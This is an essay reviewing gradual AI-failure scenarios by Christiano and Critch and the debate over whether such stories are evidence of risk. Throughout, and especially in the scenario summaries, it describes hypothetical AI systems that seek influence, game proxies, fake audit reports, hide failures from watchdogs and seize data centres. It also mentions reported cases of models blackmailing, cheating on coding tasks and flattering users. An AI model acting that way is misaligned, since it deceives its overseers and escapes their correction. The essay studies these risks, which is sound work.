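# Gradual AI-failure scenarios as evidence for risk: reception and criticism

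## The scenarios and the argument they contain

Gradual AI-failure scenarios describe how artificial intelligence could do humanity lasting harm without a sudden takeover by a single machine. In these scenarios, companies and governments hand more and more of their work to AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, and people slowly lose the ability to steer their own society. AI safety researchers wrote the best-known examples between 2019 and 2021 and published them on the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

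Most of the later debate goes back to *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Andrew Critch, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted a further story, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, on 31 March 2021. Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* on 7 April. He had written it some months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it.

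### Proxies, alignment and catastrophe

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of the actual goal. A police force cannot measure safety directly, so it counts reported crimes. This number is easy to collect and usually reflects how safe people are.

The Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when a proxy stops tracking the real goal because people optimize it hard. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke 2020) gives the example of CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that affects officers' pay and promotion. By Clarke's account, CompStat at first made cities much safer, but officers then began to misreport crimes or leave them out. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40%. Clarke took these figures from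 a podcast, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. A partly flawed proxy can still do more good than harm. Clarke thinks this may be true of the pressure on academics to publish, which distorts research without stopping much important work.

An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want. Christiano set out the idea in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) with the example of a human assistant. An assistant who buys apples because they wrongly believe the boss prefers them to oranges is aligned, but one who knows the boss prefers oranges and buys apples because the grocer pays a commission is not. The term describes an assistant's motives, not their knowledge or skill. Christiano calls the definition extremely imprecise, partly because nobody has settled what "intention" or "motive" means for a machine.

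An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, which can happen even if humanity survives. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) takes its definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, and many writers on AI risk use a similar one. Christiano told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2021) that he does not draw a sharp line between drastic and moderate losses, and instead thinks about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that would be lost.

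### Part I of the 2019 essay

Christiano begins by saying that AI failure will probably look different from the stock image of catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. His own account has two parts.

Part I begins with the example of convincing Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, or you can build a good model of his behaviour and search for the action that wins his vote. Both methods work for any goal you can easily measure over a short period. But suppose you want to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, that is, whether her victory would help create the kind of society he wants. You get no quick signal of success, so you can't rely on trial and error. You have to understand what you are doing and why it should turn out well. Christiano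 contrasts other pairs of goals in the same way, such as raising people's reported life satisfaction and helping them live good lives, or increasing someone's wealth on paper and increasing their effective control over resources.

Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems improve by training on data, widens this gap because it can test many strategies and search very large spaces of possible actions. When Tobias Baumann asked in the comments why advanced AI should favour measurable goals, Christiano replied that "machine learning" mostly refers to a few technologies for trying many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that this is not a necessary feature of AI, but he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong.

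People will try to harness the new power by building proxies for what they care about, and Christiano follows four cases to the point where the proxy comes apart from the goal:

- Corporations deliver value to consumers as measured by profit. Eventually profit comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft.
- Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and sometimes try to use the money to affect the world. Eventually they sit among advisers who manipulate them into thinking that they have had an effect.
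- Police forces drive down complaints and raise the reported sense of security. Eventually they do it by hiding their own failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.
- Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems. Eventually the laws achieve this by undermining people's ability to perceive the problems, with ever more convincing narratives about where the world is going.

For a while, people keep up by recognizing the failures, improving the proxies and adding ad hoc restrictions against manipulation. But as the system grows more complex, repairing it becomes too hard for human reasoning. People then hand the repairs over to trial and error as well, and that process optimizes for some measurable objective of its own. Large-scale attempts at a fix eventually meet the combined resistance of millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

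Christiano doubts there will be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, the wider public vaguely senses that something is wrong and pushes for reforms that don't address the problem. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Intellectuals disagree in good faith, because people really are getting richer for a while, and because the forces taking control away from humans look much like corporate lobbying or other cases of agents serving their principals badly. (The economist Robin Hanson disputes that smarter agents would make such cases catastrophic.) By the end, human values are one of many forces shaping the future, and a fairly weak one. Speaking to Filan two years later, Christiano compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose subordinates never carry out instructions, and who never works out whom to hold accountable.

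### Part II, and how it connects

Part II is about influence-seeking, in which a system gains or keeps power because power helps it pursue its goals, whatever they are. Training searches through many possible ways for a system to reason and act, and keeps those that score well. A system that understood the world and sought influence would also score well, since a good score gets it deployed. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. He worries because a wide variety of goals could lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He takes some reassurance from the gradual nature of training, since a system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. It would then be hard to remove, because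 a test for good behaviour also rewards the systems that are best at seeming to behave.

At first, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated corporation runs off with the money, and people deal with it. If they handle these small failures well, they may never get a medium-sized one to warn them. The critical point comes when society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover from many systems failing at once. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then sets off a cascade of failures, which leaves people facing powerful systems that they probably cannot get rid of. Christiano adds a quieter version in which military leaders issue an order and find that the institutions beneath them ignore it.

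The two parts describe the same world. The problems of Part I are already under way while influence-seeking systems are still gaining influence. Once entrenched, these systems can turn the slow decline of Part I into a rapid and total loss of human control. There is also no clear boundary between a proxy that has broken down completely and a system that is no longer pursuing the proxy. Part I can also play out fully on its own, without any sudden breakdown, although readers disagree about how capable and goal-directed its AI systems would have to be.

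### What Christiano said he was doing

Christiano claims less for the essay than its reputation might suggest. He states near the beginning that none of its concerns are novel. The whole essay assumes that people have failed to solve intent alignment, and he presents the two problems as the most important ones in that case. He gives no overall probability for either part, and says that any precise vision of catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely.

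In the comments, Christiano wrote that his median outcome is one in which people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He had chosen a "business as usual" setting so that readers could separate objections to the existence of any risk from objections to aggravating factors such as war or very fast progress. When the commenter Wei Dai listed other dangers that the essay omits or plays down, Christiano answered that he was only trying to clarify what happens if people fail at intent alignment, and that AI would bring other risks too. Wei Dai still worried that one vivid story would draw readers' attention away from those other dangers.

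The scenario is "gradual" in that it lacks a single decisive event, but it may still be over quickly. Carl Shulman complained in the same discussion that the essay's phrasing led readers to imagine a future without robot armies, and cited a Vox article as an example. Christiano conceded that Part I is misleading in one sense, because it dwells on the last period in which people could still have done something. To an onlooker, that period could be quite short, with a machine takeover following perhaps a year or so later.

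### Two stories from 2021

The 2019 essay passes over the repairs in a few sentences. *Another (outer) alignment failure story* is largely about them.

In this story, machine learning systems take over factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, then design new factories, choose investments and help the US military decide what to buy. Soon nobody can judge a factory design or an investment argument on its merits, so people look at whether the bank balance rises, the products sell and the cities survive in war games. Some early failures are easy to understand. A financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports revenue that does not exist. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as the enemy corrupts the communications so that everything looks fine.

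People respond sensibly by penalizing any system whose fraud is later discovered, auditing the auditors, and installing a hundred extra cameras in case someone tampers with one. The fixes work, and the systems learn to avoid anything that people would later recognize as trouble. At first, humans understand the world well enough to catch most trouble, so this is nearly the same as avoiding trouble. That changes as machines come to build the sensors, run the regulations and keep the records, with the only real goal being that nobody ever reports a problem. Watchdog systems still raise alarms, but a system trained to find frightening stories will always find some, and people can no longer tell which are real. Shutting everything down remains possible for a time, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Finally, the machinery for detecting problems breaks down without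 any report showing it. Machines seize the data centres, feed them good news forever, and stop or kill the humans who try to intervene.

In this story, society does nearly everything right, but the outcome is worse than in Part I. Christiano says that alignment is somewhat harder in the story than he expects, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse; he places the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The word "outer" in the title refers to another assumption, that the systems keep pursuing a natural extension of their training objective rather than picking up an unrelated goal. He notes that some researchers would consider this particular failure very implausible for that reason. The world goes from somewhat strange to unrecognizable in about three years, which feels a bit fast to him. He would find a much slower version significantly less scary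 because people would have time to solve the problems. The story is best read as an example of one mechanism, in which competent patching ends up hiding the failure it was meant to prevent.

Critch instead emphasizes competition between firms. In his "production web", technology companies sell management software so good that managers can automate their own jobs, and firms that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another, until together they can operate with no outside input. Roughly speaking, each maximizes production in its own industry. Consumers get plentiful, very cheap goods, so nobody can show the consumer harm that antitrust policy relies on. Once the companies switch to their own digital currencies, regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Humanity eventually becomes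 collectively certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with its survival. By then the facilities are too well defended, and too essential to basic needs, for anyone to stop them, and resources such as arable land, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until people can no longer live.

Critch then retells the story with some details changed. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate instead of dropping out, and governments do demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules either loosen them or decline. A fast version gets going within months. The ending is the same in every version. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to run its course no matter which agents carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one walker, the rest keep going and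 the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, and Critch argues that fixing individual AI systems or closing individual firms is not enough to stop it. He would also reduce the pressure itself and build more cooperative ways for firms and states to deal with one another.

Critch says he wrote to communicate a problem and did not expect to persuade anyone that it is solvable, though he believes it is. Like Christiano, he credits earlier work, including the blogger Scott Alexander's idea of an "ascended economy", a network of companies that runs without humans and comes to disregard their values. Christiano thinks solving intent alignment would be enough to avoid the production web, but Critch thinks firms with well-aligned AI could still fail to reach the agreements needed to slow down. Their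 disagreement affects what people should work on more than whether there is a danger.

### The argument in six steps

Christiano wrote Part I as a narrative and never listed its premises. The six-step argument that follows is an attempt to reconstruct the premises the narrative would need to support the conclusion that AI endangers humanity's future. It differs from the stepwise argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which starts from systems that make and execute plans and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.

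1. Gap. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue than unmeasurable ones. The premise holds only while nobody has a satisfactory way to make AI systems try to do what people actually want.
2. Adoption. Competition spreads such systems through business and government, until they do much of the work on which society depends.
3. Concealment. The indicators look good while society misses the goal. Some of the good news may be perfectly true, as with rising incomes in Part I.
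4. Failed correction. People's attempts at repair are too weak, or they meet opposition from those who profit from the systems or from the systems themselves.
5. Permanence. The result is lock-in, a state of the world that can no longer be changed even if most people come to regret it.
6. Loss. The lasting state is far worse than what was possible.

The nearest precedent is a five-point summary by Clarke, which covers the gap, the deployment of proxies across society and the growing influence of the systems. Its final point combines the remaining claims that the proxies diverge from the real goals, that humanity cannot take its influence back, and that the damage is permanent. Someone could accept some of these claims and reject others, for example by agreeing that the proxies will mislead people but expecting them to find out in time. Clarke also saw why the argument depends so heavily on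 permanence. AI systems do not directly cause human extinction in Part I, so it describes an existential catastrophe in its own right only if the world gets stuck in a worse condition. He found the essay unclear about why that would happen and how bad the condition would be. The outcomes he considers range from slow extinction to a world better than today's in which humanity achieves only a small part of its potential.

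The conclusion follows only if all six steps hold. The probability that they all do is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step given the ones before it. For illustration, if each of these probabilities were 80%, the product would be about 26%. The steps are not independent. The competition that drives adoption also puts any country that stops to make repairs at a disadvantage, so a person who becomes more confident in the second step has some reason to become more confident in the fourth.

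The 2021 stories rely on different steps of the argument. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people fail to correct what goes wrong because it stays hidden from them until the very end. In the production web story, people discover the problem while they are still alive, and the outcome then depends on whether they can still switch the machines off.

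## What a story about the future can be evidence for

Nobody has observed the production web, or a factory that fools its auditors on the scale Christiano describes. Both are invented, and an invented future can support an argument about risk in three ways. It can show that an outcome is possible, by giving one consistent course of events that leads to it. It can show that no step along the way is absurd. Or it can give people a reason to think the outcome more probable than they did before.

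A reader who thought that an AI catastrophe required one system to overpower everybody else learns something from a story without such a system. But showing that a catastrophe is possible leaves open whether its probability is one in a million or one in two. It is harder to show that no step in the story is absurd, and precedent helps. One reader of *Another (outer) alignment failure story* remarked that replacing "AI" with "complex financial product" makes Christiano's story read much like the run-up to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. A chain of reasonable steps can still be unlikely as a whole, as in the six-step argument that gives each step an 80% chance.

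Raising the estimated probability of an AI failure is the hardest thing for a story to justify, because a good writer could make good and bad outcomes equally convincing, whatever the true risk is. The attempt to write such a story may be more informative than the story itself. Christiano called his 2021 story the latest in a long series of gradually improving ones, and wanted to keep examining the parts that didn't make sense. If capable people had tried for years to write a failure story without an absurd step and had never managed it, that would be a reason to worry less. Their success is therefore some reason to worry more, though only a small one if everyone expected them to succeed.

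### What the authors claimed and what readers took away

Christiano offered *What failure looks like* as a more realistic picture of AI failure than the stock image of a sudden takeover. His claim is about which kind of failure is more likely if AI goes wrong, so a reader can accept it and still think failure improbable. He claimed even less for the 2021 story, in which he worked out what he would expect if alignment turned out to be hard.

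Readers disagreed about how much these stories show. The moderator who picked the 2021 story for promotion on LessWrong called it perhaps the most detailed yet informative story they had read about "how failure will go down", but noted that it was not Christiano's main expectation. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote in January 2021 that a number of people seemed to find Part I compelling, but that he could not see what justified this view. One commenter lowered their credence in the scenario after going back to the 2019 essay to quote its examples of influence-seeking and finding that they did not constrain any expectations about what the systems would be doing.

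### Why detail makes a story less likely

Under the conjunction rule of probability theory, the probability that two events both happen is never higher than the probability of either one. Adding a detail to a story can therefore lower the story's probability but never raise it. Readers easily miss this because details also make a story easier to picture.

Christiano's remarks on his own 2021 story show how quickly a scenario's probability can shrink when several conditions must hold together. He places the story at the 10th to 20th percentile for the difficulty of alignment, the competence of society and the outcome. He also mentions that inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal it was trained on, turns out to be a surprisingly small problem in the story. If these are treated as four independent axes, each at the 10th percentile, the probability of a world at least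 that extreme on all four is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. At the 20th percentile, it is 0.16%.

The axes are not independent. Hard alignment makes a bad outcome more likely, while a competent society makes it less likely, so the true probability could be higher or lower than the calculated one. The calculation also gives low probabilities to ordinary worlds. A world beyond the median on each of four independent axes has a probability of 6.25%, and with ten axes the figure is about 0.1%. A low probability of this kind partly reflects how many details the author chose to specify.

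The usual reply is that a story describes one of many possible failures. In the last paragraph of the 2019 essay, Christiano admits that any precise vision of catastrophe will be highly unlikely, but he claims that things probably won't go well if machine learning routinely produces influence-seeking systems and people cannot select against them. He ends the 2021 story with variations on it. In one, the systems have some arbitrary other goal and behave well only to gain power, in which case the failure would usually come earlier. In another, society is much less competent, and widespread theft by AI systems continues until the means of correcting them collapse along with civilization. If there were a thousand mutually exclusive variants, each with a probability of 0.01%, the probability of one of them happening would be 10%.

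Christiano's estimates make sense only on some view like this. He told Filan that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, counting the chance that people succeed. An expected loss of 10% implies at least a 10% chance of losing something, because no outcome can lose more than 100% of the future's value. Even at the higher figure of 0.16%, worlds at least as extreme as the 2021 story could account for less than 2% of that expected loss, so nearly all of his worry must come from other stories.

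Whether the reply works depends on how changing a detail affects the outcome. Wei Dai found the ending of the 2021 story implausible because other failures seemed likely to come first, such as nations and political factions driving people collectively insane with AI-powered propaganda. If he is right, the story is less likely, but the world is no safer. But if the story unfolds more slowly, people have more time to solve the problems, so many of the slow variants probably end well and do not belong to the family.

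A shared premise also limits the total probability of a family of stories. Christiano's variants all assume that people fail to solve intent alignment, so someone who gives that failure a 5% chance cannot give the whole family more than 5%, however many variants it includes. Violet Hour, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar point in a wider dispute about AI doom, arguing that it is not enough to list many possible causes of doom. One must also show that failure in one area, such as intent alignment, leads to a high chance of disaster even when people succeed in all the others. The family reply is a good answer to critics who attack the details of Christiano's stories, but it has little force against those who expect people to solve alignment, which is also Christiano's median outcome.

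### What an observation can change

The conjunction rule means that an author can make a story more probable by leaving details out, but a vaguer story also gives people less to check. "AI somehow leaves people worse off" is far more probable than the production web, but hardly anything you could see next year would count against it.

Under Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, news that is equally likely whether or not a failure is under way should leave your estimate unchanged. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a failure like Part I is under way. You then learn that incomes rose this year and that the official figures on crime and health look good. People in Part I do get richer for a while, so suppose the chance of this news is 90% whether the failure is under way or all is well. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the failure is under way in 100, and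 90 of those produce the good news. The other 900 are healthy, and 810 of those produce it. Of the 900 worlds that fit what you learned, 90 are failing, so the probability of failure is still 10%.

Now suppose that investigators check a sample of AI-run companies by hand, with a 30% chance of uncovering widespread invented revenue in a failing world and a 10% chance in a healthy one. If they uncover it, 30 failing worlds and 90 healthy ones remain, and your estimate rises to 25%. If they don't, 70 failing worlds and 810 healthy ones remain, and it falls to about 8%. If a finding would raise the estimate, its absence must lower it. Somebody breaks this rule if they treat discovered fraud as confirmation and a clean audit as a sign that the machines hide fraud well.

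By the same rule, prosperity is not evidence against Part I of "What Failure Looks Like", because Christiano predicts that the world will prosper. By the end of his 2021 story, nobody could use official reports to tell a failing world from a healthy one. The earlier stages are easier to test, because people still discover frauds during them.

### The thin written record

Ngo's main complaint was about the burden of proof. He called the claims in Part I highly exceptional and thought they needed exceptional evidence, but so far there was only "half a blog post" by Christiano and Clarke's follow-up. If believers had seen arguments that were not public, the lack of public scrutiny should itself reduce their confidence. Ngo's starting point was that new technologies usually do much more good than harm, and that people tend to stop the uses that harm them. (He had further objections to the AI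 systems in the story, to the failure of repairs and to the strength of competition.)

A stronger conclusion requires more exceptional evidence. Someone who starts at 1% needs evidence 11 times likelier in a failing world than in a healthy one to reach 10%, and 99 times likelier to reach 50%. Under Ngo's standard, readers who came away convinced that Part I will happen therefore need much stronger evidence than those who merely added it to a list of things to worry about.

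Ngo later added a note saying that he had apparently misread Christiano's intent and no longer fully endorsed the section. The misreading was about the kind of AI in the story, so it does little to answer the complaint that the written case was thin. Christiano's replies partly support that complaint, since he agreed that the essay had glossed over the key point of how systems trained on short tasks would behave on long ones.

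Adamczewski (2019) made an earlier version of this complaint in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, which compared the newer arguments with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had argued in detail from the alignment problem and a sudden jump in AI capabilities to a likely existential catastrophe. Christiano and Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, kept the alignment problem and dropped the jump. Adamczewski points out that the jump had supported both the claim that a single system could gain a decisive advantage over everybody else and the claim that people could not solve alignment by trial and error. Without it, the newer arguments need some other reason why trial and error would fail, and Part I spends only a few sentences on that reason.

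Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, brought the criticism to a larger audience in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). According to 80,000 Hours, the careers organization behind the podcast, he thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given that they had redirected millions of dollars and many careers. Garfinkel still supported the field's growth and considered AI among the very best things to work on. Elsewhere he warned that people who had taken so long to notice problems in the old arguments should also doubt their ability to judge new ones.

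Ben Garfinkel criticised the classic AI risk arguments in a 158-minute interview. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* points out that an interview of that length is harder to analyse critically than a formal article. Other defenders replied that the newer arguments add premises and evidence to the old ones, so the shift to them should make people more confident that someone has dealt with the basic problems. That is fair when a writer supplies the extra premises, but when people just move to a new argument after the old one fails, the move is weak evidence against the conclusion.

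The written arguments have since improved, though much more for Part II, on influence-seeking, than for Part I, on the slow drift of proxies. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* set out six premises in April 2021, three months after Ngo's complaint, and philosophers have taken up the subject in journals. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, beginning with the claim that advanced AI systems would seek power in pursuit of their goals.

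### Planning before proof

Proof may come too late to be useful. Christiano worries that people will not respond until they get a clear warning, which in Part II may never come. Carlsmith makes a related argument from Bayes' rule, which implies that if you can predict how your beliefs will change, you should change them now. So if you already expect AI to get much better, you should worry accordingly now, and not expect to become far more frightened when you see the better systems up close.

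A planner can also use a story without believing it. One reader of the 2021 story asked why the people in it, when they are scared but could still shut everything down, don't use AI negotiators to broker an international agreement to stop. Christiano answered that this was not infeasible and might be the easiest way to avoid this failure. A vaguer story would not have prompted the question. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* lists many failure scenarios for a similar purpose, in the hope that readers will notice where they disagree with each other or with their own earlier views.

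This is a good defence of writing scenarios and of cheap preparations, but it doesn't settle how much to spend. Someone choosing whether to fund work on AI, pandemics or nuclear war needs at least a rough idea of how likely each disaster is, and a scenario's usefulness to planners doesn't show that.

### The dispute over falsifiability

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of the AI company Mechanize, criticized the evidence behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The Mechanize founders argued that a theory about such systems is "functionally unfalsifiable" unless it also makes testable predictions about earlier systems. They did not ask for an actual hostile superintelligence as proof.

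Yudkowsky and Soares did cite cases, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users. Barnett and colleagues replied that these behaviours are recognizably human and so are poor support for a theory of alien drives. They also objected to the idea that friendly behaviour shows little about a system's real motives, arguing that the same reasoning could make you suspect a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone.

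S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, answered the essay almost line by line. S.K. found some of the behaviour alien, such as a ChatGPT model's fixation on spirals, and argued that human drives would be little comfort anyway, given what humans have done to each other. In the reply most relevant to evidence, S.K. explained the absence of plots by arguing that no known model could yet survive without people or take over, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If that is right, well-behaved chatbots are about equally likely whether or not later systems will be dangerous, as with the rising incomes in the example above.

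Other defenders have argued that a theory can only be falsified relative to a rival. If two theories predict the same events until the last moment, neither can be tested against the other before then, so optimists have the same problem as pessimists. Critics answered that rival theories are not always equally testable. Observation could disprove the claim that the sky is green or the claim that it isn't, but not the claim that it might be either. Both sides are partly right. An untestable claim may still be true, but high confidence in one is suspicious, including confidence that things will go well.

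Christiano's scenarios were not the target of this dispute, and they hold up better than the book does. Barnett and colleagues consider the most plausible future risks to be those with precedents in existing systems. Their examples are both proxy failures: flattery and reward hacking, in which a system games the measure used to train it. The first two steps of the argument, on the gap and adoption, also concern the near future. They would look wrong if AI systems became as good at hard-to-measure goals as at easily measured ones, or if organizations kept those systems away from important work.

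Describing the rival future as well is one way to make the later steps testable. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, does this for a more standard argument about goal-directed superhuman systems. For each gap she finds in that argument, she describes what the world might look like if the gap matters. In one of these worlds, people train AI systems to care about what particular humans care about, and the systems usually do, "as far as we can tell". The method is limited here because a world in which the systems had only learned to appear to care would fit the same description until somebody found a way to check.

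### Risks that are hard to analyse

Garfinkel later suggested that people may worry about AI partly because the subject is hard to think about. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagined a person who hears of a new threat to human survival and gives it about a 10% chance of being real. He thinks that if the person could understand the threat much more clearly, there is about a 90% chance they would worry less. People therefore tend to become less concerned about risks they can analyse, while obscure risks remain among their top concerns.

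Suppose a risk is estimated at 10%, and fully understanding it would lower the estimate to 1% nine times out of ten and raise it to 91% the tenth time. The average of those outcomes is 10%, so 10% is the right estimate for someone who cannot reach that understanding. If researchers come to fully understand nine out of ten such risks, most of the nine will probably fall to 1%. The tenth will stay at 10% and rank above them, although nobody has learned anything about it.

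Climate researchers have models with some record of success and evidence of the effects of past temperature changes. For misaligned AI, according to Garfinkel, people rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments with ambiguous concepts, the behaviour of present systems, which may differ greatly from future ones, and the single case of human evolution. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws a similar contrast between AI catastrophes, for which no comparable records exist, and the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children died before age six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation.

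Garfinkel does not conclude that the worriers are irrational. A person can expect that clearer thinking would probably make them less worried, and still put AI first because they cannot rule out a small chance that it would make them more worried. Garfinkel also warns against trusting very small probabilities. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis is badly flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is 10%. The overall probability is then about 0.5%, fifty times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is flawed.

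When evidence is this weak, people's estimates mostly stay near where they started. Garfinkel notices that some of the people most worried about AI ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as if they had started near 50% and needed evidence to lower their estimate. He starts low and wants arguments for raising his, as Ngo did with Part I. There is no agreed way to choose a starting point, and Garfinkel thinks this helps explain why estimates of the risk vary so much.

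## Whether the scenarios are too vague about the AI systems involved

Ngo wanted reasons to raise his estimate, and his first objection to Part I was about its AI systems. The first of the six steps, the gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals, depends on what kind of system pursues those goals, and Christiano hardly describes one in Part I.

### Narrow or general systems

Ngo took Part I to be about narrow systems, which people train on one easily measured quantity in one field and which can do little outside it. He thought this left the story with a dilemma. His argument has five premises:

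1. Many of the harms in Part I go well beyond basic manipulation. A police AI that hides its failures has to keep surveys and studies from exposing them. An AI that practises extortion has to foresee whether a scheme will lead to an arrest months later.
2. A narrow system could not learn this from a simple metric. The feedback on an extortion scheme arrives too late to train on, and inventive people will be working against the system, so it must take account of many things that are themselves hard to measure.
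3. Coping with all this takes reasoning roughly as powerful and general as a human's.
4. A system that can reason like that could also learn vague goals. Humans pick up new tasks from a few examples and can follow loosely worded instructions, and the more general an AI system is, the easier it should be to train it to do the same.
5. If such a system learns the wrong goal anyway, and then deceives people or resists correction, the danger is the ordinary one of a capable, misaligned agent. It is not a separate danger that comes from measurement.

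So the systems are either too weak to cause the catastrophe, or strong enough to cause it but under no special pressure to favour measurable goals. Ngo allowed for a few exceptions, mainly the manipulation of individual people. Many people can give detailed feedback on attempts to persuade them, persuading one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly enough for old data to stay useful. A narrow system might therefore become very good at persuasion, but these reasons don't apply to running a police force.

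Donald Hobson, a commenter on *What failure looks like*, had already imagined a world of narrow systems. In one example, a traffic-light controller learns to send cars round in circles because moving cars don't count as part of a jam. It never hacks into another city's lights. In another, a system meant to reduce crime makes the crime report form longer, and people soon see what it is doing. Hobson expected such systems to be no worse than modern capitalism. Later, in a comment on Clarke's 2020 essay, Hobson assumed the systems were superintelligent, with equally simple goals, and expected them to wipe out humanity as a side effect. The goals are much the same in both comments, so nearly all the difference comes from how capable the AI is, and Christiano's text was vague enough to allow both readings.

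### What Christiano meant

Christiano replied that he had not meant to say anything about narrowness. Ngo asked whether the systems in Part I, like those in Part II, understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve specific goals, and Christiano answered yes.

Ngo thought this undermined the essay's opening argument. The example of Bob's vote depends on the limits of trial and error, but a system that understands the world doesn't need trial and error. Christiano answered that developers do the trial and error, by trying many systems and keeping the one that performs well, even though they don't understand why it does. They can select this way for anything they can score, but he saw no plausible way to select for other goals.

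Christiano was worried about systems that choose actions for their long-term consequences and get better at it as the technology improves, so he did not have today's recommendation algorithms in mind either. Ngo suggested that Facebook's newsfeed steers the world towards political polarization, at least weakly. Christiano thought it did so in roughly the sense that a toaster steers the world towards more toast. The feed polarizes people through an accidental link between what they click on and what they come to believe, and a more powerful feed would not necessarily get better at polarizing them.

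After this exchange Ngo was much more sympathetic to the argument and partly withdrew his criticism. Clarke had made the same mistake and published a correction. He thinks the systems in the two parts of the essay are equally general and equally agentic, meaning that they act on their own in pursuit of goals. In *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, he therefore begins his summary of both parts the same way, with many agentic systems that slowly become more intelligent and more general. The difference is that in Part I the systems learn to pursue some measurable objective that falls short of what people want, while in Part II they learn to seek influence.

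### What the misreading shows

The readers' mistake is understandable, because Christiano writes of "trial and error" and easily measured goals in Part I and first mentions systems with a detailed understanding of the world in Part II. Clarke misunderstood what kind of AI system Christiano meant even after spending about 70 hours on his own 2020 essay and talking to around ten people. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the stories more compelling than most descriptions of the future but agreed with other commenters that Christiano's essay had few concrete details.

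The text also leaves open how much of an organization each system replaces. Clarke had pictured AI systems taking over whole institutions. Shah thought the systems would be replacing individual workers while people could still prevent the failure, so a firm or ministry might remain about as easy to understand as it is now. Clarke agreed that this was closer to Part I, but doubted that an organization staffed by AI would still be structured like a human one. People start in junior roles and gain responsibility as they learn, whereas an AI chief executive could copy its parameters to an AI in an intern's role. Shah conceded that his argument was not particularly strong.

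This vagueness makes Part I weaker evidence, because readers who picture different machines will expect different outcomes and cannot agree on what would count against the story. But the misreading doesn't refute the story. Christiano can accept that the harms require general reasoning, since he was assuming general systems all along. That leaves Ngo's claims that general systems could learn vague goals and that any remaining danger is ordinary misalignment.

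Christiano more or less accepts the claim about ordinary misalignment. He told Ngo that he didn't know whether his concern was distinct from the "second species" argument that humans could lose control of their future to more intelligent machines. A later commenter on *What failure looks like* quotes him as saying that catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" are a subset or a framing of misaligned power-seeking. If so, someone who has already estimated the risk from misaligned AI should not add more for Part I.

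Part I could still describe the most likely way for that risk to arise. One defender on LessWrong pointed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones. This method already rewards answers that fool the raters, so AI systems could start deceiving people without any plan to gain power. On this view, Part I needs fewer assumptions than the usual story about a scheming machine, at least to explain how the problem begins.

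### From short tasks to long ones

The claim that general systems could learn vague goals is harder to settle. When Baumann made a similar point about the 2019 essay, Christiano added to his reply that overcoming the bias towards measurable goals would, in a real sense, require solving alignment. Christiano and Ngo argued about how hard that would be, and their disagreement was ultimately about generalization, or how a system behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on.

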